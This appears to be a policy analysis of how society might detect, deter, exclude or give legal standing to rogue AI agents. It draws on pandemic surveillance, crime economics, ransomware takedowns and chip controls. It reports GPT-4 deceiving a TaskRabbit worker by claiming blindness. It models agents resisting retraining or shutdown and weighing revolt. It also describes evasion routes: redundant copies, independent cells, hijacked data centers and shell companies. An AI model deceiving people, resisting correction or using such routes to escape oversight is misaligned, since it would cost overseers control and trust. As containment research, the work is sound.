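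Watching for exponential growth could also help detect rogue agents. Monitors usually look for known kinds of bad behavior, which a careful agent will avoid. A group of accounts whose use of computing power keeps doubling is much harder to disguise, even if each account behaves well. Many successful start-ups would show the same pattern, so someone would have to investigate each case.

In 2022 Esvelt estimated that the United States could monitor wastewater at all 328 of its ports of entry for less than a billion dollars a year. Existing monitoring is much smaller. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) presents the first two years of CASPER, a network that includes SecureBio. The paper covers 1,206 samples from 27 sites, or about 45 per site, while Esvelt recommends sampling every day. By March 2026 SecureBio had reported 1.3 trillion sequencing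 reads, which made CASPER the source of most public data of this kind. But according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, sensitive real-time monitoring for many known and unknown pathogens doesn't exist yet.

More sampling won't automatically fix this. SecureBio has also studied airplane wastewater with Ginkgo Biosecurity and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because long-distance travelers can spread a new disease quickly. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, explains that success can depend more on how much other microbes obscure the virus than on whose waste is in the sample.

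In an early success, Lungfish (2026), a team that sequences wastewater, found measles in two US states before anyone had reported a case there, which gave health officials time to encourage vaccination. This is good evidence that the method can detect a disease before doctors report it, but weaker evidence about a new disease, because officials already knew what measles was and had a vaccine for it.

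With an unknown virus, governments would first have to decide whether to believe the alarm. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) imagines that a monitoring system finds an unfamiliar respiratory virus in the wastewater of three large cities. Its sequence differs by 15% from known flu strains, and an AI system marks it as a possible new threat, but nobody is known to be ill. Closing schools would do great harm if the alarm was false, and so would waiting if it was real. The center argues that governments must set rules for such decisions while they build the technology, or they may end up with "an expensive data generator". By the earlier arithmetic, detecting an outbreak on day 21 and debating it for three weeks is no better than detecting it on day 42.

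### Why more computing may not help

A vaccine can be designed quickly and still arrive too late to stop a virus from spreading widely. Esvelt notes that scientists can design one within a day of reading a virus's genome, but testing, approving, manufacturing and distributing it take far longer. American and international plans aim for a vaccine within 100 days. Scientists in South Africa sequenced the omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus on November 11, 2021, and 100 days later it had infected a quarter of people in the United States and perhaps half of those in Europe.

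So an AI that designed vaccines instantly would save about one day in a hundred. Puri concludes that even if public institutions had far more computing power than attackers, it might still be much easier to use AI to create a bioweapon than to get a vaccine to a whole population. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on the majority having more resources, because a 99-to-one advantage in computing doesn't give defenders 99 times as many factories or nurses, at least not within a few months.

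Computing does help with the parts of defense that consist of information. *METAGENE-1* (2025) presents an AI model trained on wastewater sequences and intended for pandemic monitoring. The Institute for Progress's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes using frontier models to analyze billions of sequencing reads a day. Repairing the DNA screening tools was also a software job. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI's potential to expand the solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threat. That seems right for screening and detection. AI may also speed up trials and manufacturing, but even a vaccine delivered in 50 days would have been too late for many of the people who caught omicron.

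### Protection against unknown germs

The better reply to Puri is that defenders can do the slow physical work before an attack. They can install air filters and germicidal lamps without knowing which virus to expect, whereas they can't stockpile a vaccine for a virus they have never seen.

Esvelt's first proposal is protective equipment for the workers who supply food, water, power, policing and healthcare, about 10% of the US population. A battery would drive filtered air into a mask that people could wear all day. In 2022 nobody had developed a version that was cheap, comfortable and reliable enough, though Esvelt thought developing one would take no scientific breakthrough. Esvelt put the cost at under $300 per person for a seventh of the population. If that means $300 per worker, the United States would pay about $15 billion. The equipment would keep essential services going, but only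 if workers get a warning and put it on.

Passive protection works without a warning. Better ventilation is one kind, though bringing every building up to aircraft-cabin standards would be expensive and often noisy. Esvelt has higher hopes for far-ultraviolet light (200 to 230 nanometers). It kills viruses and bacteria but barely penetrates the outer layer of skin or eyes, so lamps could run while people are in the room.

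Protection can be useful without stopping an outbreak. If each patient would otherwise infect three others, protection must prevent more than two-thirds of infections to make the outbreak shrink. But suppose germicidal lamps only slow the spread, so that cases double every six days instead of every three. After 42 days, there are 128 cases per initial case instead of about 16,000. Defenders who notice the outbreak after six weeks face as many cases as they would have after three weeks without the lamps.

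By 2022, laboratory studies had shown that a dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimeter removes about 90% of germs, but nobody had measured how much the lamps reduce transmission between people. The safe dose was also in dispute. An American professional body allowed 478 millijoules per square centimeter of skin a day. Spread over eight hours, that is enough to remove 90% of germs every minute or two. An international body's limit was 23, at which removing the same share of germs takes about twenty times as long. Esvelt doubted that the lamps then on sale could contain a new disease as contagious as measles, even at the higher limit.

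Esvelt expects employers to pay for the lamps because common infections cost the United States about $2,000 per worker a year. That was optimistic at 2022 prices, when lighting 100 square meters cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year, or $1,000 to $2,000 per worker if ten people worked there. At the upper price, the employer would break even only if workers caught no common infections, at work or at home. LEDs could be much cheaper, but they first needed to become at least 50 times more efficient.

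An employer also considers only sick days among its own staff, so governments will probably have to pay for research into how much of this light is safe and for the first lamps in crowded buildings.

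## What the handling of criminals, insurgents and rogue states shows

Every society contains people who will harm others for gain. Police and courts deter some of them by threatening punishment and lock up some of the rest. Property owners harden targets with locks and guards, and governments deny everyone the most dangerous materials, such as plutonium. Hardening and denial also work against germs and worms. Deterrence doesn't, but it might work on an AI agent that weighs what it might lose against what it might gain.

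### Deterrence and its arithmetic

The standard model of deterrence comes from a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted 1974). In Becker's model, people commit an offense if they expect to do better from it than from spending their time some other way. An offender gains Y, has a probability p of conviction, and faces a punishment as bad as losing f dollars. The expected utility of the offense is

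EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where U is how much the offender values a given sum. For somebody who values every dollar equally, this comes to Y − pf, the gain minus the expected punishment.

Suppose a theft would bring in $1,000, the chance of conviction is 10%, and prison would be as bad as losing $20,000. The expected punishment is $2,000, so the thief expects to lose $1,000 and doesn't steal. A 20% chance of a punishment half as bad would deter this thief equally well. Real offenders seem to respond more to the probability than to the severity, which in Becker's model means they enjoy taking risks.

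Suppose the thief is instead an AI agent that keeps copies of itself on other computers. If the police delete the copy that stole the money, another carries on, and the agent loses only the cost of a replacement, say $50. Its expected punishment is $5, compared with $2,000 for the human thief. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would lose $50 and gain $1,000, so raising p can't deter it. f is also close to zero for an agent that has no copies but doesn't mind being deleted. Many agents would probably avoid deletion, because most goals are easier to pursue while running, but an agent that expects its developer to replace it next month would lose little by being deleted now.

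Defenders can change other parts of the calculation:

| Situation | Expected profit per theft |
|---|---|
| Human thief, 10% chance of conviction | −$1,000 |
| Agent with copies, 10% chance of detection | $995 |
| Same agent, certain detection | $950 |
| Same agent, but defenders detect half of thefts and recover the money | $475 |
| As above, and each attempt costs $500 | −$25 |
| 10% chance of detection, which exposes every copy and destroys an operation worth $100,000 | −$9,000 |

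Recovering the money and making each attempt take more resources both work without relying on fear. Fear becomes useful again if catching one copy of an agent lets defenders find the others. That is plausible when the copies run the same model and behave alike, but it also gives the agent a reason to make them differ.

Becker also asked how many offenses a society should permit, because police, courts and prisons cost money too. He cites an estimate that crime and the fight against it cost the United States about $21 billion in 1965, almost 4% of national income, although more than a third of that was spending on illegal goods and services, mainly gambling. By the same reasoning, the best number of rogue agents may be above zero if finding the last few would cost more than the harm they do. This reasoning applies only to steady losses, and it would be reckless to apply it to agents that might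 cause a catastrophe.

### How terrorist groups end

Some people commit crimes for a cause and accept a high risk of prison or death. *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) covers 648 terrorist groups that were active at some point between 1968 and 2006. According to *the end of terror* (2013), by the security association ASIS, 268 of them had ended, 244 were still active, and 136 had splintered, meaning that members joined or founded other groups and kept using terrorism. The book's summary says that 62% of groups ended, but this includes those that splintered. The share that ended without splintering is 41%.

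Of the 268 groups that ended, 43% did so by turning to nonviolent politics, with or without a formal settlement. Police and intelligence agencies broke up 40% by arresting or killing key members, 10% achieved their goals, and military force defeated 7%. Police ended far more groups than armies did, partly because nearly two-thirds of the groups had fewer than 100 members, and local police were better placed to recruit informants and identify key members. The United Freedom Front, for example, claimed about ten bombings around New York in the early 1980s and stopped after police arrested all seven of its known members.

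Groups that grew into insurgencies were much harder to stop. About half of those that ended reached a settlement, a quarter won, and armies defeated about a fifth. Groups with more than 10,000 members won over 25% of the time, while those with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. This is a good reason to act against rogue agents while there are few of them.

The most common ending for the groups Jones and Libicki studied, a turn to politics, may not be available for rogue agents. Jones and Libicki found that groups with narrow goals were the most likely to end this way. An agent that wants a modest amount of computing power has a narrow goal, so a deal is conceivable, but somebody would have to enforce it on every copy of the agent. The equivalent of arresting key members would also achieve less if any copy could do any job.

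Jones and Libicki consider target hardening too weak to lead a campaign against terrorism. If an airport is guarded, terrorists can attack a market instead. Hardening works better in software because a patch protects every machine that installs it. Its poor reputation in counterterrorism therefore shouldn't carry over to rogue agents that mostly attack computers.

### How fast hacker networks grow back

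Criminal hackers are a closer comparison because they can replace a seized website in hours. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of an international operation against services that knock websites offline for a fee by flooding them with traffic. In December 2022, police seized the sites of 48 services, about half of those then operating. Twenty-three never came back. The other 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023, police seized the sites of 11 services, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned after a median of 42 hours.

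Still, the returning sites lost 80% to 90% of their visitors. The December operation cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but for six weeks at most, and the May operation had little effect. Even if every operation had worked as well as the December one, police would have needed about nine a year to keep attacks down. In an earlier operation, in December 2018, police seized 15 such sites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that three days later, one of them had a new address that ranked among the world's million most popular sites.

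Vu and colleagues describe a British campaign that deterred attacks for only a few thousand pounds, spent on search advertisements warning would-be customers that these attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, though the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Many customers were young and didn't know they were breaking the law. An AI agent would probably already know, so it would learn nothing new from such a warning.

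Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment, are more serious criminals. *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, 2024) examined 29 actions against them, mostly by police and governments. In 12 cases the gang had already stopped or changed its name. In the other 17, eight gangs continued, seven stopped and two took a new name. Seizing the server on which a gang published stolen data seems to have helped most. Five of the eight active gangs that lost a server stopped, compared with two of the nine that faced only other measures. Yet nine of the 13 experts the researchers interviewed expected such seizures to be merely symbolic.

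These numbers are small, and some of the gangs would have stopped anyway. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that the average type of ransomware lasted only 70 days in 2022. They tested whether more than zero gangs stopped, which is too easy a test to pass. Most of the gangs that continued listed fewer victims afterward, but the average drop was not statistically significant. One gang, Cl0p, listed 66 victims before police arrested six people in 2021 and 464 victims after the arrests.

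Other criminals also replaced the gangs that police broke up. The Record's *Ransomware gang takedowns causing explosion of new, smaller groups* reports that about 50 new gangs had appeared each year for three years while about 30 had closed. The ten largest gangs' share of attacks fell from 69% in 2022 to about half because police infiltration had made it dangerous to belong to a big organization, but total attacks still rose. TechRadar's *Takedowns and arrests didn't slow down ransomware in 2025*, which uses a different count, reports 126 to 141 active gangs in 2025.

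Ordinary organized crime has a similar turnover. In 2024 Europol, the European Union's police agency, listed the 821 most threatening criminal networks. Two years later, over three-quarters of them had left the list but 533 new ones had emerged, according to Clubic's *Plus de budget, plus de pouvoir, Europol se justifie* (2026). The total had therefore fallen from 821 to at most about 740. A network can leave the list without anyone breaking it up, so the departures don't show how much the police achieved.

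In the model of arrivals, growth and removal, the police remove gangs quickly, but new ones arrive at least as fast. Societies tolerate this because each gang does limited damage, but the same record would be a disaster if a single gang could kill a million people.

### Could rogue AIs survive in separate cells?

Insurgents and hackers often organize in cells, small groups that know little about one another, so that the police can't follow a trail from one to the next. Rogue AIs might do the same, with dozens or hundreds of cells that each have their own computers, money and security methods. The argument is that the world has failed to eliminate human networks of this kind despite enormous effort, so it would probably also fail against AI cells about as skilled as people. Their survival wouldn't imply that they could gain much of the world's computing power or take over.

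A few surviving cells can replace all the ones that defenders find. If there are 100 cells and defenders have a 90% chance of finding each one within a year, independently of the others, about ten will survive. The chance that defenders find all 100 is less than 1 in 30,000. If each survivor then sets up nine more cells, there will be about 100 again.

But the analogy assumes, among other things, that cells fail independently. Human cells contain different people with different habits, whereas copies of one model may choose similar hiding places and make the same mistakes, which would help defenders. An agent could try to vary its methods, but in the coordination games described earlier, language models were bad at choosing differently from one another.

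The argument also assumes that cells can keep their hardware. Suppose a capable model needs ten servers with eight data-center chips each. A hundred cells would then need 8,000 chips, plus electricity and someone to replace broken parts. By the AI industry's standards, 8,000 chips is a small number, so scarcity alone wouldn't stop them. Much would depend on whether suppliers check who is buying or renting the chips.

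Human networks usually have a refuge as well. Jones and Libicki note that terrorist groups need money, safe houses and recruits, and Meurs and colleagues point out that ransomware criminals often live in countries unlikely to prosecute them. If even one country tolerated rogue agents in its data centers, eliminating them could be impossible.

The cells would tend to fall behind over time. A ten-year-old rifle is still dangerous, but a rogue agent with a few thousand chips would struggle to improve as fast as companies with millions, and its victims would have better defenses every year. If governments paused AI development for safety reasons, however, the cells would have a chance to catch up. Hiding also limits how much they can do, because agents that use more chips and do more business leave more evidence.

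The argument gives a convincing reason not to expect the cells to be eliminated completely, but a much weaker reason to expect them to grow. A society that can keep them small, poor and outdated may be able to live with them.

### Where nonproliferation held and where it failed

Governments try to control the materials for weapons that could kill millions, not just keep the number of offenders low. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors check their civilian nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to work toward disarmament. The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates limits on nuclear exports, and the Australia Group does the same for chemical and biological materials.

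Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons have worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure or destroy weapons and materials there through the Nunn–Lugar program. No terrorist group is known to have obtained a nuclear bomb.

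The failures mostly involved governments. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq hid a weapons program from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. A determined state that has its own territory and scientists, and can work for decades, can often get around controls that would stop a small group.

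Controls are also weaker when a weapon's ingredients have many ordinary uses. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin from industrial chemicals and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Police broke up the group only after the attack.

### Treating AI chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes extending nonproliferation to AI. Its "rogue actors" are terrorists and small pariah states, but much of the plan would also apply to rogue AI agents. It calls for governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, because the chips are physical, few companies can make them, and computing power largely determines what an AI can do.

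Sellers would need a license that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would check that the chips were where the records said, using tamper-evident cameras to help, and confirm that old ones had been disposed of. A chip can also measure signal delays to locate itself to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, which is enough to identify most countries. It could stop working unless it regularly received a fresh authorization, or connect only to chips on an approved list.

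Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against terrorists and disloyal employees. They consider it implausible that companies could keep weights from a superpower, and think that trying would drive away much of the industry's talent. They would also ban the release of open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist. The United States wanted Russia to guard its uranium because neither country would gain if terrorists got hold of it, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China might cooperate for the same reason.

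Export controls have been credited with helping to make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare. That seems right for nuclear terrorism, but the effect of the controls is hard to separate from the difficulty of building a bomb and the small number of people who want to build one.

Expiring authorizations are the most promising part of the plan against rogue agents. Defenders normally have to find a rogue agent before they can stop it. If its chips shut down every month unless an authority renews their authorization, the agent has to keep persuading that authority that it is a legitimate customer. But this won't stop an agent that hijacks part of a licensed data center whose owner renews the authorization without knowing the agent is there, or one that runs on older chips that lack the feature.

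The comparison with uranium is weakest for model weights, because a thief who copies a model once can make any number of further copies. Chips are somewhere in between, as hard to produce as enriched uranium but with as many ordinary uses as industrial chemicals. With millions in use, losing track of one in ten thousand would leave hundreds unaccounted for, and a cell in the example above needs only 80. So chip controls could probably keep rogue agents from building anything large, but they can't reliably keep every agent off every chip. They will also become less effective as smaller models become more capable.

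### Why human rogues are easier to live with

Rogue agents combine features of all three fields:

| | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks | Criminals, terrorists and rogue states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | Minutes to days | Cases can double every few days | Months or years to recruit and train, though a website can return in hours |
| Detectability | Low for careful intruders | Low until people fall ill, unless monitoring finds the germ first | Fairly high, because witnesses and accomplices talk |
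| Physical bottlenecks | Few | Synthetic DNA and laboratories | Strong for nuclear weapons, weak for guns and many chemicals |
| Effect of deterrence | Weak when attackers live out of reach | Strong for most governments and scientists, none on the germ | Strong for most people, weak for the most committed |
| Worst plausible single outcome | Long failures of power, water and banking | Possibly billions of deaths | Nuclear war for states, a destroyed city for terrorists |

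An agent can spread like a computer worm while also planning as a criminal does. If it obtained a biological weapon, the worst outcome it could cause would be the one in the middle column.

Imprisoning a human criminal mostly stops that person's attacks, whereas deleting one copy of an agent may have no effect on the rest. Human organizations also take time to replace the people they lose. A skilled bomb maker or hacker needs months or years of training, but an agent's replacement has all its skills from the moment it starts running. Software has already made training time less of a protection against human criminals. Authorities from nine countries have shut down KillSec, a ransomware gang responsible for almost 1,000 attacks, and identified its main operator as a 16-year-old, according to Eurojust's *Teenagers suspected of leading ransomware group arrested during international operation*.

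A terrorist also depends on other people for money, a place to stay and explosives, any of whom might call the police. Copies of an agent could give one another much of this help without any risk that one would inform on the others for a reward. They would still need chips and electricity, which for now means dealing with humans somewhere.

Bengio and Bostrom point out that people who want to commit mass murder rarely have the means, and this may be the most important protection. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a huge scale and one in ten thousand has the skill, with no connection between the two. Among eight billion people, 8,000 would have the motive, but on average fewer than one would have both. If everyone had the skill, all 8,000 would be dangerous.

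Every copy of a highly capable model has the same skills, so only a lack of motive or of access to materials would keep a rogue agent from committing mass murder. Indifferent goals make that less likely, but a person could give an agent a murderous goal.

Investigators who seize a working copy of a rogue agent can restart it from the same point thousands of times and see how it responds to different offers, threats and traps. Police can't do this with a captured burglar, who remembers each interview and learns from it. What investigators learn from the seized copy may apply to every copy still at large.

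## Shutting rogue agents out of the economy, or giving them legal standing

A rogue agent that has left its developer's computers has to run somewhere else, and most data center owners charge for that. If it needs 80 data-center chips, like the cell described earlier, and rents them at $2.50 an hour each, they will cost $4,800 a day, or about $1.75 million a year. It also needs rental accounts, which usually require an email address, a phone number and a way to pay.

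Economic exclusion means making it hard for rogue agents to get resources. Some scholars would instead let AI agents own property and sign contracts, because they think an agent with something to lose will behave better.

### What an agent has to buy or take

Economic exclusion doesn't stop an agent from hijacking other people's computers instead of renting its own, so it is only useful alongside decent security. But a large model could easily lose access to hijacked chips, because the chips are expensive and their owners have good reason to check who is using them.

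The agent could also rent a model instead of the hardware to run one. A small program on a cheap server can send every hard question to a commercial AI model and act on the answers. This might cost only a few dollars a day, but the company that runs the model can read the questions and close the account.

Some services require a human, but an agent can hire one. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) describes a safety test of OpenAI's GPT-4 in which testers had the model use the odd-job site TaskRabbit to find someone to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked why it needed help, the model pretended to be blind. Checks that require only proof of a human are therefore weak.

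Earning money honestly was harder, at least in 2025. That spring, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude lost money, partly because it sold some goods below cost and customers talked it into discounts. Models have improved a great deal since then. *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026) reports that by September 2026 AI agents were shopping and paying on their own, and banks and card networks were racing to verify who or what was spending the money. A person or company ordinarily owns the money an agent spends, so a rogue agent that supported itself would have to hide that its money had no such owner.

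### Checking the customers of cloud providers

Banks must verify their customers' identities before opening an account. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government impose a similar duty on companies that rent out computing power. American cloud providers then had no obligation to verify a customer's identity, even for access to advanced AI chips. Under the proposal, they would verify their largest customers, keep records, look for fraud and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

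Renting out chips gives governments more control than selling them. Governments can't recall a chip after export, but a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time. The provider also knows roughly how much computing each customer does, because it bills for chip-hours.

Egan and Heim mention rogue agents only in a footnote. They imagine an AI that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power, perhaps to copy itself, and they want providers to verify that such customers are legitimate legal entities. But they designed the scheme for companies that train frontier models, and it leaves a big gap by excluding the computing power used to run them. Suppose the checks applied only to customers that used 10^26 operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required companies to report training runs. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, an agent with 80 chips would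 take about 40 years to reach that level.

A scheme to catch rogue agents would therefore have to check much smaller customers, as banks do, which would annoy many students and start-ups. An agent could still split its purchases among several providers unless they shared information, which is one reason Egan and Heim want providers to work together.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. The proposal had not become law by March 2025, the date of the copy used for *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws.

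A different rule did take effect, on November 19, 2026. The Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS, issued it to stop companies from getting around chip export limits by using the chips remotely in third countries (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips to a data center if they know that it will sell a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100s, an older AI chip. An agent that rented 80 of them would not reach it alone, and an agent that used an American shell company would be outside the rule altogether.

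### Identifying agents

Gordon reports that Zhuoqun Bian, president of the Chinese company Ant Group's Ant Digital Technologies, warned in September 2026 that financial firms would soon have to "know your agent" as well as their customer. A bank that receives a payment order from an agent needs to know whose agent it is and what that person has allowed it to buy. It also needs a way to stop the agent without freezing the owner's other payments.

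*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes shared tools for this. With an identifier, a shop could tell which agent it was dealing with. Other tools would link the agent to a person or company responsible for it, and let somebody certify facts about it, such as the tests it has passed. Companies have started to build some of these tools. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, users sign a digital "mandate" that records what their agent may buy.

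Identifiers can shut out an agent that has no owner if shops refuse to deal with agents that lack an identifier. They don't stop a misaligned agent that still works for a respectable company, because it has a valid identifier, though they would help investigators trace what it did. An agent could also pose as a human customer. Stricter rules for agents will increase the need for websites to check that their customers are human, which many people would reasonably dislike.

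*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomasev and colleagues, considers keeping trade between agents in a separate market. The main design choice is how easily money and goods can move between that market and the human economy. If they move freely, a crash or fraud among agents can spread to the human economy. With only a few controlled exchange points, a rogue agent might earn a fortune in the agent market and still be unable to rent a data center. But agents are useful largely because they can do things like book flights and pay bills in the human economy, so their users will want fewer restrictions.

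| Check | What it looks at | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money-laundering laws | Bank customers' identity and suspicious payments | In force in most of the world |
| US remote-access rule | Where a cloud customer has its headquarters | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| US cloud customer identification | Identity of foreign cloud customers | Proposed in January 2024, not law by March 2025 |
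| "Know your agent" payment checks | Who or what is spending money | Banks and card networks developing them |
| General system of agent identifiers | Which agent is acting, and for whom | Proposed |
| Separate markets for agents | What passes into the human economy | Proposed |

Lawmakers did not have rogue agents in mind when they wrote either of the rules now in force. But the money-laundering laws have been in effect for more than three decades, so they are the best available evidence on how well this kind of exclusion works.

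### The record of money-laundering controls

Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that anti-money-laundering controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Authorities intercept about $3 billion a year of the estimated $3 trillion that criminals generate. Compliance costs banks and other businesses more than $300 billion, over a hundred times what authorities recover, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021).

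Pol admits that the data are poorly validated and that the findings can't be definitive. Nobody can count criminal income directly. F&D Magazine's *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (2026) gives the long-standing estimate of illicit finance as 2% to 5% of world GDP, or about $1.8 trillion to $4.4 trillion in 2019. Others have put the share intercepted somewhat higher. The United Nations estimated 0.2% worldwide in 2011 and Europol 1.1% in Europe in 2016, according to the financial news site interest.co.nz, but even the higher figure leaves criminals with almost 99% of the money.

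A better criticism is that the share intercepted is the wrong measure. The controls could be worthwhile if they helped the police catch criminals, or if they made laundering so expensive that some crimes were no longer profitable. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) summarizes Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter's 2025 review of the evidence for such effects. In the United States, reports from banks and casinos frequently help investigators build cases against drug traffickers and human smugglers. But there is no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive.

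Nazzari and Reuter put much of the blame on the countries and banks that were supposed to run the system. The United States pressed other countries to adopt strict controls but left lawyers and real estate professionals out of its own. Almost every large American and Western European bank has paid fines for violations, and many of those violations involved the board of directors. Handling criminals' money is often profitable, and large fines don't seem to hurt a bank's share price.

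Cloud providers would have the same conflict of interest. A rogue agent that pays its bills on time is a good customer, and a provider that vets customers less strictly than its rivals will attract more such agents. Strict checks also hurt bystanders. Banks often cut ties with poor countries to reduce their own risk, and South Sudan has struggled to get international finance as a result. A small software company there might have the same trouble renting computers.

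### What leaky controls can still do

Exclusion may work somewhat better against rogue agents than against criminals. A drug dealer can launder money once and buy a house with it, but an agent has to keep paying for computers as long as it runs. If each monthly payment carries a 5% chance of losing the account, the agent has only a 54% chance of keeping it for a year. If the risk per payment is 0.1%, that chance rises to about 99%.

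A rogue agent can't legally own anything, so it needs a stolen identity or a person to act as its front. That person could keep the money, and the agent couldn't go to court to get it back.

Controls can slow agents' growth without catching any of them, by making them pay fronts and launderers. Suppose an agent earns $130 for every $100 it spends on computing, and uses the $30 profit to start more copies. If fronts and launderers take 20% of its income, or $26, the agent has $4 left. Its growth rate, the g of the earlier model, falls by almost nine-tenths. At 25%, the agent loses money and can't pay for new copies. But an agent that earned $500 for every $100 would still keep $300 of its $400 profit after the same 20% cut. So exclusion works best when agents have thin margins, which is likely if they compete with millions of law-abiding agents for the same work.

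For this purpose, the price of laundering matters more than the share of money that authorities intercept. Nazzari and Reuter found no sign that the price is rising, which is therefore more discouraging than Pol's figure of 0.1% for the share intercepted.

### Why an excluded agent might fight

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, argue that leaving AIs without legal rights makes conflict with them more likely. Their argument concerns AIs that are roughly as capable as people and have goals partly different from their owners'. Under current law, such an AI is property, with no rights or duties of its own. A company that owns one would prefer a model whose goals overlap with its own by 80% to one whose goals overlap by 40%, so it has a strong incentive to replace or retrain the AI. The AI can foresee this, and because it already expects to lose everything, the threat of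 punishment does not deter it any further.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks too. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if they had left each other alone.

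In the model, a legal right not to be deleted can produce a peace in which humans still exploit AIs but treat them less badly, so that AIs get 1,500 and humans 3,500. AIs prefer this to the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. But this works only if there is more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack yields a total of 3,999, there is not enough to give AIs more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, because humans would gain by breaking it.

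Trade benefits both sides, so Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. An AI might then supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. A single contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave nobody able to sue. A long series of small deals can do more to prevent an attack, because attacking would destroy the profits from all future deals.

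Even then, peace isn't guaranteed, because attacking is still the best choice for a side that expects to be attacked. Each side has to believe that the other wants to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights openly in law would help create this trust.

Salib and Goldstein would withhold some other rights. AIs with a right to copy themselves could soon outnumber people. A right to privacy would let AIs develop new capabilities unseen, and a right to improve themselves could suddenly upset the balance of power. They take no firm position on whether AIs should be able to vote.

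### The choice to comply or revolt

A simpler calculation, with made-up numbers, illustrates the dispute. Suppose a successful revolt is worth 100 to an agent and a failed one is worth nothing. If a revolt has a 5% chance of success, attempting one is worth 5 on average. Under exclusion, compliance is worth 0, because the agent expects its owner to shut it down. With property and contract rights, compliance might be worth 10.

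| Situation | Value of revolt | Value of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 5 | 0 |
| Exclusion, with security that cuts the chance of success to 0.5% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Property and contract rights | 5 | 10 |
| The same strong security, plus a small legal stake | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rights, after wealth has raised the chance of success to 15% | 15 | 10 |
| Rights, but competition keeps the agent's income low | 5 | 2 |

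If agents are completely shut out of the economy, better security makes a revolt less likely to succeed but never makes compliance the better choice for them. When security is strong, though, a very small stake is enough to change that. A developer might be able to offer one without any change in the law, for example by promising some computing power to a model that admits to having misaligned aims. But the model couldn't sue if the company broke its promise.

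The last row makes Salib and Goldstein's argument hard to apply to a minority of agents. Their model treats all AIs as one player, so humans who want AI labor have to deal with misaligned AIs. If 99% of agents are loyal, those agents can do most of the same work for little more than the cost of running them. A misaligned agent with a bank account might then earn hardly anything and have little reason to protect its legal income.

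If agents could own property, courts could penalize them by taking it. Deleting one copy of an agent hardly deters the others, but a court could fine an account they all relied on, in proportion to the offense. Investigators would first have to connect the offending copy to the account, so giving agents legal rights would require the same identifiers as shutting them out of the economy.

### What rights would not prevent

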